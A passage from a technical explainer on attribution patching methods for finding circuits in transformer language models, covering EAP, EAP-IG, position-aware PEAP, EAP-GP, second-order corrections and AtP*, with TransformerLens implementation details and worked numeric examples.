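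GPT-2 stores the weights for all its queries, keys and values in one large matrix, which TransformerLens first divides into three. Applying the full query matrix to every head's copy of the input would waste computation, because it would produce twelve queries for each copy and eleven would be discarded. According to a comment in the source file shown in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/generalized_components/joint_qkv_attention.py* (2026), the library avoids this by multiplying each copy only by its own head's share of the weights.

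### Working back from the key

The other method makes no copies. It uses the gradients that an ordinary backward pass gives at every query, key and value vector, since these vectors already belong to individual heads. Nanda's original code worked back from these gradients to the residual stream.

Take a key, and let $\hat{x} = (x - \bar{x})/\sigma(x)$ be the normalised stream. Once the learned scale and offset of the normalisation are part of the neighbouring weights, the key is $k = W_K \hat{x} + b_K$. If $g_k$ is the gradient of the metric with respect to $k$, the chain rule gives the gradient with respect to $\hat{x}$ through this key alone:

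$$h = W_K^\top g_k$$

The same step with $W_Q$ or $W_V$ gives the gradient through a query or a value. Nanda's essay prints this as `W_K @ key`, but the sentence around it makes clear that `key` should be the gradient of the key. Multiplying the weights by the key itself would give a vector that does not depend on the metric at all. (The code needs no transpose because TransformerLens stores the matrix the other way round.)

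The gradient still has to pass back through normalisation. The exact result is

$$g = \frac{1}{\sigma(x)}\left(h - \overline{h} - \hat{x}\;\overline{h \odot \hat{x}}\right)$$

where a bar denotes the mean of a vector's entries and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Nanda treats $\sigma(x)$ as fixed and uses $h/\sigma(x)$. Leaving out $\overline{h}$ makes no difference in TransformerLens, which by default adjusts the weights so that the entries of every source's output average zero. Leaving out the last term does change the scores. That term removes the part of the gradient that points along the stream itself, since stretching the stream in its own direction leaves $\hat{x}$ unchanged. Code that works back from the keys can include the term at little cost, because it needs only $\hat{x}$ and $\sigma(x)$ from the clean run.

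This method stores 64 numbers per query, key or value instead of 768. Multiplying by the weight matrices takes about 21 million multiplications per token in GPT-2 small, less than a fifth of a forward pass, and the program can do it one layer at a time. A simple test for mistakes is to check that the exact gradients for a layer's 36 endpoints add up to the residual stream's gradient just before the attention layer minus its gradient just after.

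Working backwards can score edges but cannot patch them, because an exact edge patch needs a separate input for each endpoint it changes. Researchers who plan to check the best-scoring edges with exact patches still need the split-input code, though not necessarily for every layer at once.

### Shared keys and values

Models such as Llama 3 use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share keys and values. Each layer of Llama-3-8B has 32 query heads but only eight sets of keys and values, each shared by four query heads. If a graph of this 32-layer model has one key endpoint and one value endpoint per group, it has 805,681 edges. If it instead treats every query head as having its own key and value, it has 1,592,881.

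The code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/components/grouped_query_attention.py* (2026) stores one set of key and value weights per group. By default, it computes one key per group and repeats that key for each head in the group when calculating attention. If the user turns on `ungroup_grouped_query_attention`, it repeats the weights first and computes a separate key for every head. The model's output is the same either way.

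Ungrouping shows which of the four heads uses a source, and it lets an experimenter corrupt the key for one head while the other three receive the original. The unmodified model cannot produce that combination, because its four heads always share a key. Ungrouping makes little difference to attribution scores, since the score of a shared key is the sum of the four ungrouped scores. However, scores within a group can cancel in that sum, just as the scores of a query and a value can.

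Memory matters more in these larger models. At 16-bit precision, Llama-3-8B's split inputs take up about 12.6 megabytes per token with grouped keys and values, and twice that without grouping. A thousand tokens would need 12.6 or 25 gigabytes, compared with about 16 gigabytes for the model's weights.

### Changes in TransformerLens 3

Much of the existing circuit-finding code uses `HookedTransformer`, the original model class in TransformerLens. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* says that this class is deprecated as of version 3.0 and will be removed in the next major version. Its replacement, `TransformerBridge`, wraps models from the Hugging Face library instead of reimplementing them.

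The first concerns normalisation. The original class copies the residual stream and then normalises each copy, so the gradient at a copy is the endpoint gradient that EAP requires. The new code makes its copies inside the attention module. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists normalisation as a separate component before this module, so the copies hold the normalised stream. The gradient there corresponds to $h$ in the derivation above, not $g$. Multiplying it by the raw change in a source's output leaves out the division by $\sigma(x)$. Because $\sigma(x)$ differs between layers and tokens, this omission can change the ranking of edges. A researcher can tell whether a program's copies are unnormalised by checking whether they match the sum of the saved source outputs and the biases.

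The other detail affects merged inputs in models with grouped keys and values. The new code can give each head one copy of the input for its query, key and value together. With 32 query heads and eight groups, it makes 32 copies and passes the first eight to the eight sets of keys and values. Copy 1, counting from zero, then supplies the query of head 1 but the key and value of heads 4 to 7. An ordinary run gives the right output because all the copies are identical, but a patch or gradient at copy 1 combines parts of different heads. The coverage listing shows that the library's tests never ran this line. With separate query, key and value inputs, the code makes the right number of copies for each, which avoids the problem.

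### How four programs compare

The four programs below use the original TransformerLens class for GPT-2. EAP-IG is the code for Hanna and colleagues' paper, which replaces EAP's single gradient with an average of several.

| Program | Head inputs | Head outputs | Token positions | Point of patch or gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Separate query, key and value, or merged | One per head | Patched together in the main experiments | Before normalisation |
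| EAP code | Same graph as ACDC | One per head | Scores added together | Before normalisation |
| EAP-IG | Separate inputs required | One per head | Scores added together | Before normalisation |
| auto_circuit | Separate or merged | One per head | Together, or separate if all prompts have the same length | Before normalisation |

EAP-IG also will not run on a model with grouped keys and values unless the user ungroups them. The programs handle normalisation the same way, so two of them should give similar scores to the same edge if they use the same prompts, metric and type of gradient. A larger difference from other work is that these programs usually treat an edge as one object wherever it occurs in the prompt.

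### Edges that cross token positions

Wang and colleagues' manual circuit for the two-name task specifies where each head acts, such as at the second "John" or at the final word. A circuit from ACDC or ordinary EAP includes each edge at every position or at none. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) identify two errors that result from summing an edge's scores over positions. Scores of opposite sign at different tokens can cancel, just as they can between prompts. Also, an edge that scores 1 at each of twelve tokens outranks one that scores 10 at a single token.

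They measured both errors by ranking GPT-2 small's edges for the two-name task under different rules. Taking absolute values before summing over positions, instead of afterwards, changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while using the same rule on different subsets of the prompts changed only 3.9%. Taking each edge's largest score at any position, instead of the sum of its absolute scores, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between subsets. The disagreement between rules was smaller for the top 10% of edges, but still about 12%.

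EAP can keep a separate score for each position, but only for edges whose source and endpoint are at the same token. The gradient of a key at "Mary" combines the key's effects on every later token whose query is compared with it, so the score shows where information enters a head but not which positions the head moves it to. Nanda had suggested splitting queries, keys and values by both source and destination position, but noted that this would be harder to code.

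Haklay and colleagues' method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), adds edges inside each head that run from one position to another. For a head that reads from position $j$ and writes at position $t$, there are three:

- The value edge replaces $v_j$ with its corrupted value and keeps the attention weights.
- The key edge replaces $k_j$, which changes the attention score between $t$ and $j$.
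- The query edge replaces $q_t$, but only in the comparison with $k_j$. The scores for all other positions still use the clean query.

PEAP computes the head's new output $\mathrm{out}_t^{*}$ after each of these changes and multiplies the difference by the gradient at the head's output:

$$\hat\Delta = (\mathrm{out}_t^{*} - \mathrm{out}_t)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial\, \mathrm{out}_t}$$

The differences have a simple form. For the value edge, the head's output changes by

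$$\mathrm{out}_t^{*} - \mathrm{out}_t = A_{tj}\, W_O\,(v_j^{\text{corr}} - v_j)$$

For the key and query edges, only one attention score changes, so the weights on all the other positions keep their proportions to one another. If $A_{tj}^{*}$ is the new weight on position $j$ and $\bar{v}_{-j}$ is the average of the other values, weighted by attention, then

$$\mathrm{out}_t^{*} - \mathrm{out}_t = (A_{tj}^{*} - A_{tj})\, W_O\,(v_j - \bar{v}_{-j})$$

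In the example with "Mary" and "John", lowering the score by 1 reduces the weight on "Mary" from 0.75 to about 0.525. The two values differ by 8, so the metric changes by −1.80. This matches the exact effect in the earlier table, whereas EAP estimated −1.5. PEAP is more accurate here because it recomputes the softmax instead of approximating it linearly. It still approximates everything after the head linearly, as EAP does.

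In a real model, replacing a query changes its comparisons with all the keys at once, and softmax makes the resulting attention weights depend on one another. The effects of the separate query edges therefore may not add up to the effect of replacing the whole query.

PEAP needs no additional model runs for these edges, but their number grows with the square of the prompt's length. For a 16-token prompt, GPT-2 small has 519,856 edges between components at the same position and 58,752 attention edges, including those from a token to itself. Haklay and colleagues report an average of about 593,000 edges for one version of the two-name task in GPT-2 small and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B.

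### Building a circuit from position-specific scores

Simply keeping the edges with the highest scores can leave pieces that do not connect the input to the output. This is a greater risk when every component has a separate copy at each token. PEAP instead uses a greedy search, adapted from Hanna and colleagues:

1. Start with only the output node at the final position.
2. Among the edges that lead into nodes already in the circuit, add the one with the largest absolute score, along with its source.
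3. Repeat until the circuit has the chosen number of edges.
4. Remove any node that has no path back to an embedding, together with its edges.

The search can miss a strong edge if the only route from that edge to the output begins with a weak edge. The advantage is that every edge it keeps lies on some route through the model.

Combining scores from different prompts raises another problem, because the fifth token may be a name in one sentence and a verb in the next. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that occur in the same order in every prompt. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another can both be the subject, even though they have different numbers of tokens. If $f_x(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $x$ that correspond to an edge $e$ between spans, the score of $e$ is

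$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D}\; \sum_{e' \in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

where $D$ is the set of prompts and $g_x$ gives the scores for prompt $x$. The method finds a circuit between spans and then translates it back into token-level edges to test it on each prompt. Scores can still cancel within a span, so the choice of spans affects the result.

People can write these schemas by hand, but Haklay and colleagues also had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, write and apply them. In one version the model received only example prompts, and in another it also received a mask marking the tokens to which the metric was most sensitive, based on the gradient at each token's embedding.

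The difference appeared in the year task described earlier, here with prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17". Claude put all four digits of the starting year in one span without the mask, but with the mask it separated the first two digits from the last two, as people had done. The split matters because only the last two digits decide which endings are valid.

### What the position-aware circuits recovered

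Haklay and colleagues tested the method on the year task and the two-name task in GPT-2 small, and on the two-name task and a gender-bias task in Llama-3-8B. For each task, they used 500 prompts to find circuits and another 500 to evaluate them. Their main measure, which they call hard faithfulness, is how often the circuit and the full model predict the same next token.

Position-aware circuits matched the full model's choices with far fewer edges than ordinary EAP circuits. On the year task, they needed several orders of magnitude fewer edges for similar faithfulness. The schemas that Claude wrote with the mask produced circuits about as faithful as those from human-written schemas, and slightly more faithful on the two-name task in Llama-3-8B. Haklay and colleagues suggest that the human schema, designed for GPT-2 small, may suit the larger model less well.

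Part of the reduction in edges comes from how the comparison counts them. An ordinary circuit has to include each chosen edge at every position, so an edge that matters at one token of a twelve-token prompt counts twelve times. An attention edge counts even more times, once for each pair of positions. But the circuits also really differ, because the extra copies carry clean values when the circuit is tested, including at positions where the edge has nothing to do with the task.

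In the gender-bias task, the choice of prompts still limits the result. The model must identify which profession a pronoun refers to in sentences where stereotypes favour the wrong answer. Haklay and colleagues searched for the circuit using only prompts on which Llama-3-8B gives that biased answer. Each prompt could be corrupted in several ways, and each way would reveal a different part of the mechanism. To avoid choosing one, they replaced activations with averages over 16 examples that covered all the combinations of pronoun and stereotype.

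The method also depends on spans appearing in a consistent order. In the two-name task, the correct name comes first in some sentences and second in others, so one schema cannot keep the names separate in both kinds of sentence without reversing some edges. Haklay and colleagues therefore searched for a circuit in each kind separately. A single span covering both names would allow one search, but it would mix the signals from the correct and incorrect names.

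## Errors from curvature, and estimates that use more than one gradient

A gradient gives the slope of the metric at one point, but a patch moves an activation away from that point. If the slope changes along the way, the estimate is wrong. Researchers have measured this error in several models and tried to reduce it by taking gradients at more than one point or by estimating the curvature.

### How large the errors are

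Nanda compared estimated and exact node patches in GPT-2 small on the two-name task. The two agreed well for heads' outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, but badly for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. Gradient estimates are more reliable for small changes, and most heads contribute only a small part of the stream. The first MLP layer contributes a large part, because the stream contains little else at that point. Nanda also thinks this layer works as an extension of the embedding. Embeddings represent separate tokens, so a point halfway between two of them may not correspond to anything the later layers can use.

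In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found a similar pattern in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters, though they did not test every kind of activation in every model.

| Patched activation | Median error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Attention head | 4–7% |
| MLP neuron, after its nonlinear function | 4–6% |
| MLP neuron, before its nonlinear function | 33–35% |
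| Whole residual stream | 42–45% |

The two rows for neurons differ because a patch made before the nonlinear function has to pass through it.

These figures may not carry over to other kinds of model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. The correlation between estimated and exact effects was 0.09, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

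For edges, Syed and colleagues compared EAP scores with exact patches on the docstring task, in which a four-layer model completes the documentation of a Python function. The fit was poor, with an $R^2$ of 0.27 and a best-fit slope of 0.531. They took the slope to mean that EAP makes effects look about twice as large as they are, but the slope is low mainly because the points are scattered. The slope of an ordinary least-squares line equals the correlation times the ratio of the two standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the estimates and the exact effects must have almost the same standard deviation.

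Overestimation explains the worst outliers. Syed and colleagues moved each of these edges gradually from its clean value to its corrupted one and plotted the logit difference. Every curve was concave. For the most extreme edge, the logit difference rose at first and then levelled off, so extending the initial slope greatly overestimated the increase. All the outliers they plotted were edges from the embedding. They suggest that the curves bend because a weighted average of two embeddings is an input the model never normally receives.

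### Saturation

The opposite error occurs when the clean run starts in a saturated region, where the function's slope is close to zero. A gradient taken there gives an estimated effect near zero, even if a patch would move the activation to a steeper region. Nanda lists three common cases: an attention weight near 0 or 1, a token the model is already almost certain of, and an MLP neuron with a very negative input.

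Suppose the metric is the output of a neuron that uses GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's MLP layers. A patch that raises the neuron's input from −4 to 2 raises its output by 1.95, but the slope at −4 is about −0.0005, so the estimate is −0.003. A patch from 2 to −4 lowers the output by 1.95, but the slope at 2 gives an estimate of −6.51. The estimate therefore misses the effect when the patch starts in GELU's flat region and exaggerates it when the patch ends there. Nanda considers exaggerating an effect less serious than missing one, because exact patches of the top-scoring components will reveal the exaggeration.

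The two-layer network from earlier has the same problem on its corrupted input, where the slope of $f_1$ is 0. A gradient taken in that run gives an estimated effect of 0 for restoring the clean value on $f_0 \to f_1$, but restoring it raises the output by 4.

The whole model is in this position when the metric is the KL divergence from the clean predictions, whose gradient at the clean run is zero, as noted earlier. With $P$ for the clean predictions and $Q$ for those of the run being measured, the slope with respect to each logit of that run is

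$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)}{\partial z_i} = q_i - p_i$$

These slopes stop being zero once $Q$ moves away from $P$. Suppose the clean run gives "Mary" a probability of 90% and "John" 10%, and a patch makes the two equally likely. The divergence rises from 0 to 0.37, but the estimate from the gradient at the clean run is 0. Halfway through the change in the logit difference, the probabilities are 75% and 25%, and multiplying the slope there by the full change gives 0.33. An estimate that uses a gradient from an intermediate point can therefore include an effect that is missing from the clean-run estimate.

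### Averaging over several inputs

If we average the slope over the distance an activation moves, the average times the distance equals the exact change. For the edge $f_0 \to f_1$, patching moves $f_1$'s input from 3 to 1. At a fraction $t$ of the way, the input is $3 - 2t$ and the slope is $2(3 - 2t)$. The slope averages 4 over the path, and multiplying by the change in the source, −2, gives the exact effect, −8. The estimate from the single gradient at the clean input, 6, was −12.

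This average requires several forward and backward passes per edge, whereas an exact patch requires only one forward pass. The average therefore doesn't save computation, but it is useful for understanding the error.

Hanna and colleagues made the idea practical by moving the whole input at once, so that all edges share the same runs. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), blends the token embeddings of the two prompts and runs the model on the blends. If $g_v(\alpha)$ is the endpoint gradient when the embeddings are a fraction $\alpha$ clean and $1 - \alpha$ corrupted, the score with $n$ steps is

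$$\hat\Delta^{\mathrm{IG}}_{uv} = (\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}} - \mathrm{out}_u)^\top \, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{k=1}^{n} g_v\!\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)$$

With one step, this is ordinary EAP. *Beyond Patching* (2026), a more recent paper on finding circuits, still presents EAP-IG as the remedy for a metric that is flat around the clean input. EAP-IG also allows KL divergence as the metric, because the predictions on blended inputs differ from the clean ones. With KL divergence, the last of the $n$ gradients is still zero, since it is taken at the clean input.

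When the input to the two-layer network is $\alpha$, $f_1$ receives $3\alpha$ and its slope is $6\alpha$. The average slope between the corrupted and clean inputs is 3, so the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ scores $-2 \times 3 = -6$, and the edge from the input to $f_1$ scores $-3$.

| Edge | Exact effect | One gradient | EAP-IG, averaged over the whole line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → $f_0$ | −10 | −14 | −8 |
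| Input → $f_1$ | −5 | −6 | −3 |
| $f_0 \to f_1$ | −8 | −12 | −6 |
| $f_1 \to$ output | −9 | −9 | −9 |

EAP-IG's scores for the two edges into $f_1$ add up to −9, the change in $f_1$'s output when both edges are corrupted. The exact effects add up to −13 because both include the middle term of $(2 + 1)^2 = 4 + 4 + 1$. The effect is $-(4 + 4)$ for $f_0 \to f_1$ and $-(1 + 4)$ for the other edge. EAP-IG splits the middle term equally between the edges, giving scores of $-(4 + 2)$ and $-(1 + 2)$.

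EAP-IG therefore divides the effect of a joint change among the edges, and an edge's score need not equal the effect of patching that edge alone, however many steps the method uses. Zhang and Wang draw the same distinction between an edge's contribution when everything changes together and a component's isolated effect. The exact effect of patching one edge is the right measure for predicting what happens when only that edge is corrupted. When a researcher tests a circuit, thousands of edges are corrupted together, so an edge's share of the joint effect may be the better guide.

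The division is exact in this example because $f_0$ is linear, so $f_1$'s input changes at a constant rate as the prompts blend. In a transformer, the sources' outputs follow curved paths, but EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference between their values on the two prompts, so the scores of edges into an endpoint may not add up to the joint change. EAP-IG also depends on blended embeddings, the unusual inputs that Syed and colleagues blamed for their worst errors. Another version blends node outputs instead, but it needs separate runs for each layer. Hanna and colleagues found that the two versions produced circuits of similar quality.

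### Steps, cost and accuracy of EAP-IG

Hanna and colleagues use five steps. The corrupted run, five forward passes and five backward passes together take about four times as much computation as EAP, if a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes. Zhang and Wang measured 4.9 seconds for EAP-IG and 1.6 seconds for EAP when scoring all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples.

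EAP-IG is based on integrated gradients, a 2017 technique for scoring inputs that typically takes 20 to 300 steps. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, three steps were enough to find circuits about as good as those from 50, though two steps failed on the year task. The researchers suggest that three may be enough because a clean and a corrupted sentence are much closer together than a photograph and the black image that often serves as its baseline, and because finding a good circuit may not require an accurate average. Averaging just the clean and corrupted gradients did about as well as EAP-IG on five of their six tasks.

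The choice of points also affects the error. With five steps, the formula above samples blends that are 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% clean, which leans towards the clean side. In the two-layer network this gives an average slope of 3.6 instead of 3, and the scores for the edges into $f_1$ become −7.2 and −3.6. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), which studies how altering a model's activations can make it refuse requests, samples the middle of each interval instead, at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. In this network, that gives the exact scores of −6 and −3. Both rules use the same number of gradients, but for smooth functions in general, the midpoint rule's error shrinks with the square of the number of steps, while the original rule's error shrinks only in proportion to the number of steps.

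To test whether EAP-IG estimates the effects of exact patches better than EAP does, Hanna and colleagues patched every edge of GPT-2 small on all six tasks. The correlation between EAP-IG's scores and the exact effects was above 0.8 on every task, and EAP's was always lower. But EAP-IG's average error was only slightly smaller, and on some tasks it was no smaller. EAP's ranking of all the edges was closer to the exact ranking, and EAP-IG did better mainly among the top 50 edges or fewer.

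These results are compatible because a few edges with large effects dominate the correlation, while the thousands with little effect dominate the average error and the full ranking. EAP-IG appears to do better on the edges most likely to enter a circuit, but it is not a more accurate substitute for exact patching in general, despite what the two-layer example suggests.

### Choosing a different route

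The straight line between two prompts can itself cross flat regions. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *EAP-GP* that the gradient for one edge on the two-name task was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the line. With only five steps, some of the averaged gradients then contribute almost nothing.

Their method, EAP-GP, chooses its route using the model. It starts at the clean input $\gamma_0$. At each step it measures the distance between the model's current output and its output on the corrupted input, then moves in the direction that reduces this distance fastest:

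$$\gamma_{j+1} = \gamma_j - \frac{d_j}{\lVert d_j \rVert}, \qquad d_j = \nabla_{\gamma_j} \lVert G(\gamma_j) - G(x^{\text{corr}}) \rVert^2$$

The edge score is the change in the source times the average endpoint gradient along this route.

The derivation of EAP-GP has gaps. Every step has length 1, so five steps may not end at the corrupted input. On a curved route, the exact change in the metric is the sum of each gradient times its own step. EAP-GP instead multiplies the average gradient by the overall difference between clean and corrupted values, so its estimate may not equal the exact change. On flat stretches, where the metric barely changes, a small gradient is correct, and the average goes wrong only if too few points fall on the steep part.

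Zhang and colleagues evaluated the circuits, not the accuracy of the individual scores. They used faithfulness, on a scale where 100% matches the full model and 0% matches its performance on corrupted prompts. With 2.5% of GPT-2 small's edges, the results on the two-name task were:

| Method | Faithfulness | Time |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 13 seconds |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 50 seconds |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 233 seconds |

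This circuit size is the most favourable to EAP-GP. With 1% of the edges, EAP-IG scored 42.5% and EAP-GP 41.1%, and with 1.9% both scored about 65%. On a task about categories, such as completing "diamonds, and other" with "gems", EAP-GP led at every size tested. On the year task, two of the paper's tables give conflicting results about which method did better at the same circuit size. Choosing the route seems to help on some tasks, but it takes nearly five times as long as EAP-IG, and we can't tell from these experiments whether the scores are closer to exact edge effects.

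### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang keep the isolated effect as the target and estimate the next term of the Taylor expansion. If a patch changes an activation by $\delta$, the corrected estimate is

$$\hat\Delta^{(2)} = \delta^\top \nabla m + \tfrac{1}{2}\, \delta^\top H \delta$$

where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of the metric's second derivatives with respect to that activation. The program never has to build this matrix. It computes the gradient, takes its dot product with $\delta$, and runs a second backward pass from the result, which gives $H\delta$ directly.

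For the edge $f_0 \to f_1$, the second derivative of $y^2$ is 2 and $y$ changes by −2. The extra term is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 2 \times (-2)^2 = 4$, which moves the estimate from −12 to −8. This is the exact effect because $y^2$ has no terms above second order.

In this example the source $f_0$ is linear, and all the curvature comes from the layer that takes it as input. Zhang and Wang find that later layers also contribute most of the curvature in real models. The curvature of the metric with respect to an MLP neuron's input was typically 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's own nonlinear function, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750%. Zhang and Wang make the same criticism of AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues' improved method. Like relevance patching, AtP\* changes how the estimate treats particular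 operations.

A second-order correction still uses information from only one point. When the GELU neuron goes from 2 to −4, the curvature at 2 changes the estimate from −6.51 to −8.45, further from the true −1.95. In the other direction, the slope and curvature at −4 are both almost zero, so the corrected estimate is −0.04 instead of +1.95. A single correction therefore also fails when the neuron starts out saturated. Dividing the patch into $K$ smaller steps, and computing the first- and second-order terms at the start of each, reduces the error. Five steps give +1.98, and for smooth functions the remaining error shrinks roughly as $1/K^2$. Averaging five midpoint gradients along the same line gives +1.96 with half as many backward passes.

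Zhang and Wang tested the correction on attention heads. Their main measure is the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | One gradient | Correction, one step | Correction, five steps | Ten gradients along each head's own line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, two names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 3.3% |
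| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | Not run |
| Gemma-2-2B, factual recall | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 17.3% |

A single correction step more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M, where the patch moves the heads too far for the expansion to be accurate. The five-step correction and the ten-gradient estimate use the same number of backward passes, and their errors were statistically indistinguishable on seven of nine tasks.

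The remaining errors in the last two rows are hard to attribute to curvature. Enough gradients along a head's own line should recover its exact effect, but the error on Pythia-410M was still about 18% with 35 gradients. Some other difference between the estimates and the reference measurements may be responsible.

### When the correction is worth computing

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term as a warning. Their reliability score compares it with the first-order estimate $\hat\Delta$:

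$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\lvert \delta^\top H \delta \rvert}{2\,\lvert \hat\Delta \rvert}$$

For $f_0 \to f_1$ this is $4/12$, or 0.33, just above the threshold of 0.3 that they recommend. On Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 40% of components, including 89% of those with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged components had errors that large.

One success was head 4.11 on the two-name task in GPT-2 small. Its exact effect was 0.77, the seventh largest, but the first-order estimate was 0.17, which ranked it 27th. Its reliability score was 1.32. The correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th.

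Zhang and Wang propose scoring every component, flagging the unreliable ones and correcting only those. But the reliability score already contains the correction, so correcting only some components saves no computation once every component has been scored. For a single head or edge, the isolated correction takes one forward pass and two backward passes, while an exact patch takes only one forward pass and has no error. For head 4.11, the exact patch would have given 0.77.

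Calculating the corrections together would take much less compute. Zhang and Wang describe a version that applies every component's change at once and computes each component's share of $H\delta$, using two backward passes per prompt. But that product includes the interactions between components, so the scores become shares of a joint change instead of isolated effects. For the two edges into $f_1$, the combined change is −3, and the shares of the second-order term are 6 and 3 instead of 4 and 1. The corrected scores are then −6 and −3, the same as EAP-IG's.

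*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) spends the extra computation on exact patches instead. It starts from the observation that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts for the same task. With a budget of $B$ exact patches per prompt, the estimate for component $i$ is

$$\hat\Delta_i^{\text{new}} = \begin{cases} \Delta_i & \text{if } i \text{ is one of the } B \text{ patched components} \\ \hat\Delta_i + c_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

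where $\Delta_i$ is the exact effect, $\hat\Delta_i$ the ordinary gradient estimate, and $c_i$ a correction learned from exact measurements on earlier prompts or on the same one. This needs no second derivatives and keeps the isolated effect as its target. For the components it does not patch, its accuracy depends on their errors remaining similar from one prompt to the next.

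## Errors from attention, normalisation and cancellation

The corrections described so far treat everything after a patched component as one unknown curve. Other methods change how the estimate handles particular operations where the gradient is misleading, such as the softmax in attention and the division in layer normalisation. A separate problem arises when a component affects the output through several paths whose effects nearly cancel.

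### Saturated attention

When a head looks almost wholly at one token, the gradient to its query and key is close to zero. Take the earlier head that reads from "Mary" (value 4) and "John" (value −4), with the head's output as the metric. Let $s$ be the attention score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". With two tokens, softmax reduces to

$$A = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}}, \qquad m = 8A - 4, \qquad \frac{\partial m}{\partial s} = 8A(1 - A)$$

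Suppose $s$ is 6 on the clean prompt, so the head puts 99.75% of its attention on "Mary", and that a corrupted query changes $s$ to −6. The head's attention moves to "John" and the metric falls from 3.98 to −3.98, a change of −7.96. The gradient estimate is only −0.24, because the slope at 6 is 0.02. If the head's attention is evenly divided at the start, the gradient instead overestimates the size of the change.

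| Change in $s$ | Exact effect | Gradient estimate | Estimate with recomputed attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −7.96 | −0.24 | −7.96 |
| 0 to −6 | −3.98 | −12.00 | −3.98 |

The last column uses the remedy in AtP\*, by Kramár and colleagues. For a query at position $i$, the program calculates the new attention weights $A^*_{ij}$ exactly and uses the gradient only from there on:

$$\hat\Delta = \sum_j \left(A^*_{ij} - A_{ij}\right) \frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

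In the first row, the two weights change by −0.995 and +0.995, and their slopes are the two values, 4 and −4. The result is exact because nothing nonlinear follows this head. In a real model, the later layers still add error.

Queries are easy to handle, since the program only has to combine the corrupted queries with the clean keys. Keys take more work because each key affects the attention of every later token. Recomputing all the weights separately for each of $T$ keys would take time proportional to $T^3$. However, patching one key changes only one score per query, so the other weights keep their proportions, as they do for PEAP's key edges. If the patch changes the score by $\Delta s_{ij}$, the new weight is

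$$A^*_{ij} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{ij}} + \Delta s_{ij}\right)$$

and the remaining weights scale up or down together to fill the rest. This reduces the time to $T^2$. Correcting all the queries and keys in a model takes less computation than two forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues tested attribution patching on Pythia-12B with a prompt that gives a city and asks for its country, using Barcelona as the clean city and Beijing as the corrupted one. Plain attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often ones whose patches greatly changed the attention weights. Recomputing the weights corrected most of these errors.

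This result need not conflict with Zhang and Wang's finding that most curvature comes from later layers, not from the operation next to the patched component, because their evidence about local curvature comes from MLP neurons. A query or key feeds straight into a softmax that may be almost completely flat, so handling that step exactly can matter more there than elsewhere.

### Effects that cancel

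Suppose that corrupting a node directly lowers the metric by 5, but also causes a later layer to compensate and raise it by 4. The exact effect is −1. If the gradient overstates the compensation by a quarter, the estimate is $-5 + 5 = 0$, so a moderate error on one route makes the node seem irrelevant.

AtP\* deals with this through GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's $L$ layers. Each time, it sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, which removes every route through that layer. If $\hat\Delta_u^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate for node $u$ without layer $\ell$, the final score is

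$$\frac{1}{L - 1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \left|\hat\Delta_u^{(\ell)}\right|$$

The divisor is $L - 1$ because dropping the node's own layer always gives zero. A node with only a direct effect therefore keeps its ordinary score.

If the node above is in the first layer of a five-layer model and the compensation comes from the third, dropping the third layer leaves the direct effect of −5. The other four estimates are zero, so the score is $5/4 = 1.25$. In a 36-layer model such as Pythia-12B, the same node would score only $5/35 = 0.14$. GradDrop can raise a hidden node in the ranking, but its score is a poor measure of the effect's size.

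This requires $L$ extra backward passes, or about half as many if the program reuses intermediate results. For Pythia-12B, even the reduced number takes about as much computation as 37 forward passes.

Kramár and colleagues divided each node's direct effect by its total effect to provide evidence that cancellation causes these misses. If the ratio is well above 1, other routes cancel most of the direct effect. The three neurons in Pythia-12B that GradDrop helped most had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 for neurons with any direct effect. The first two ratios fit the explanation, but the third neuron has no direct effect, so if cancellation hid it, the opposing routes must both have passed through later layers.

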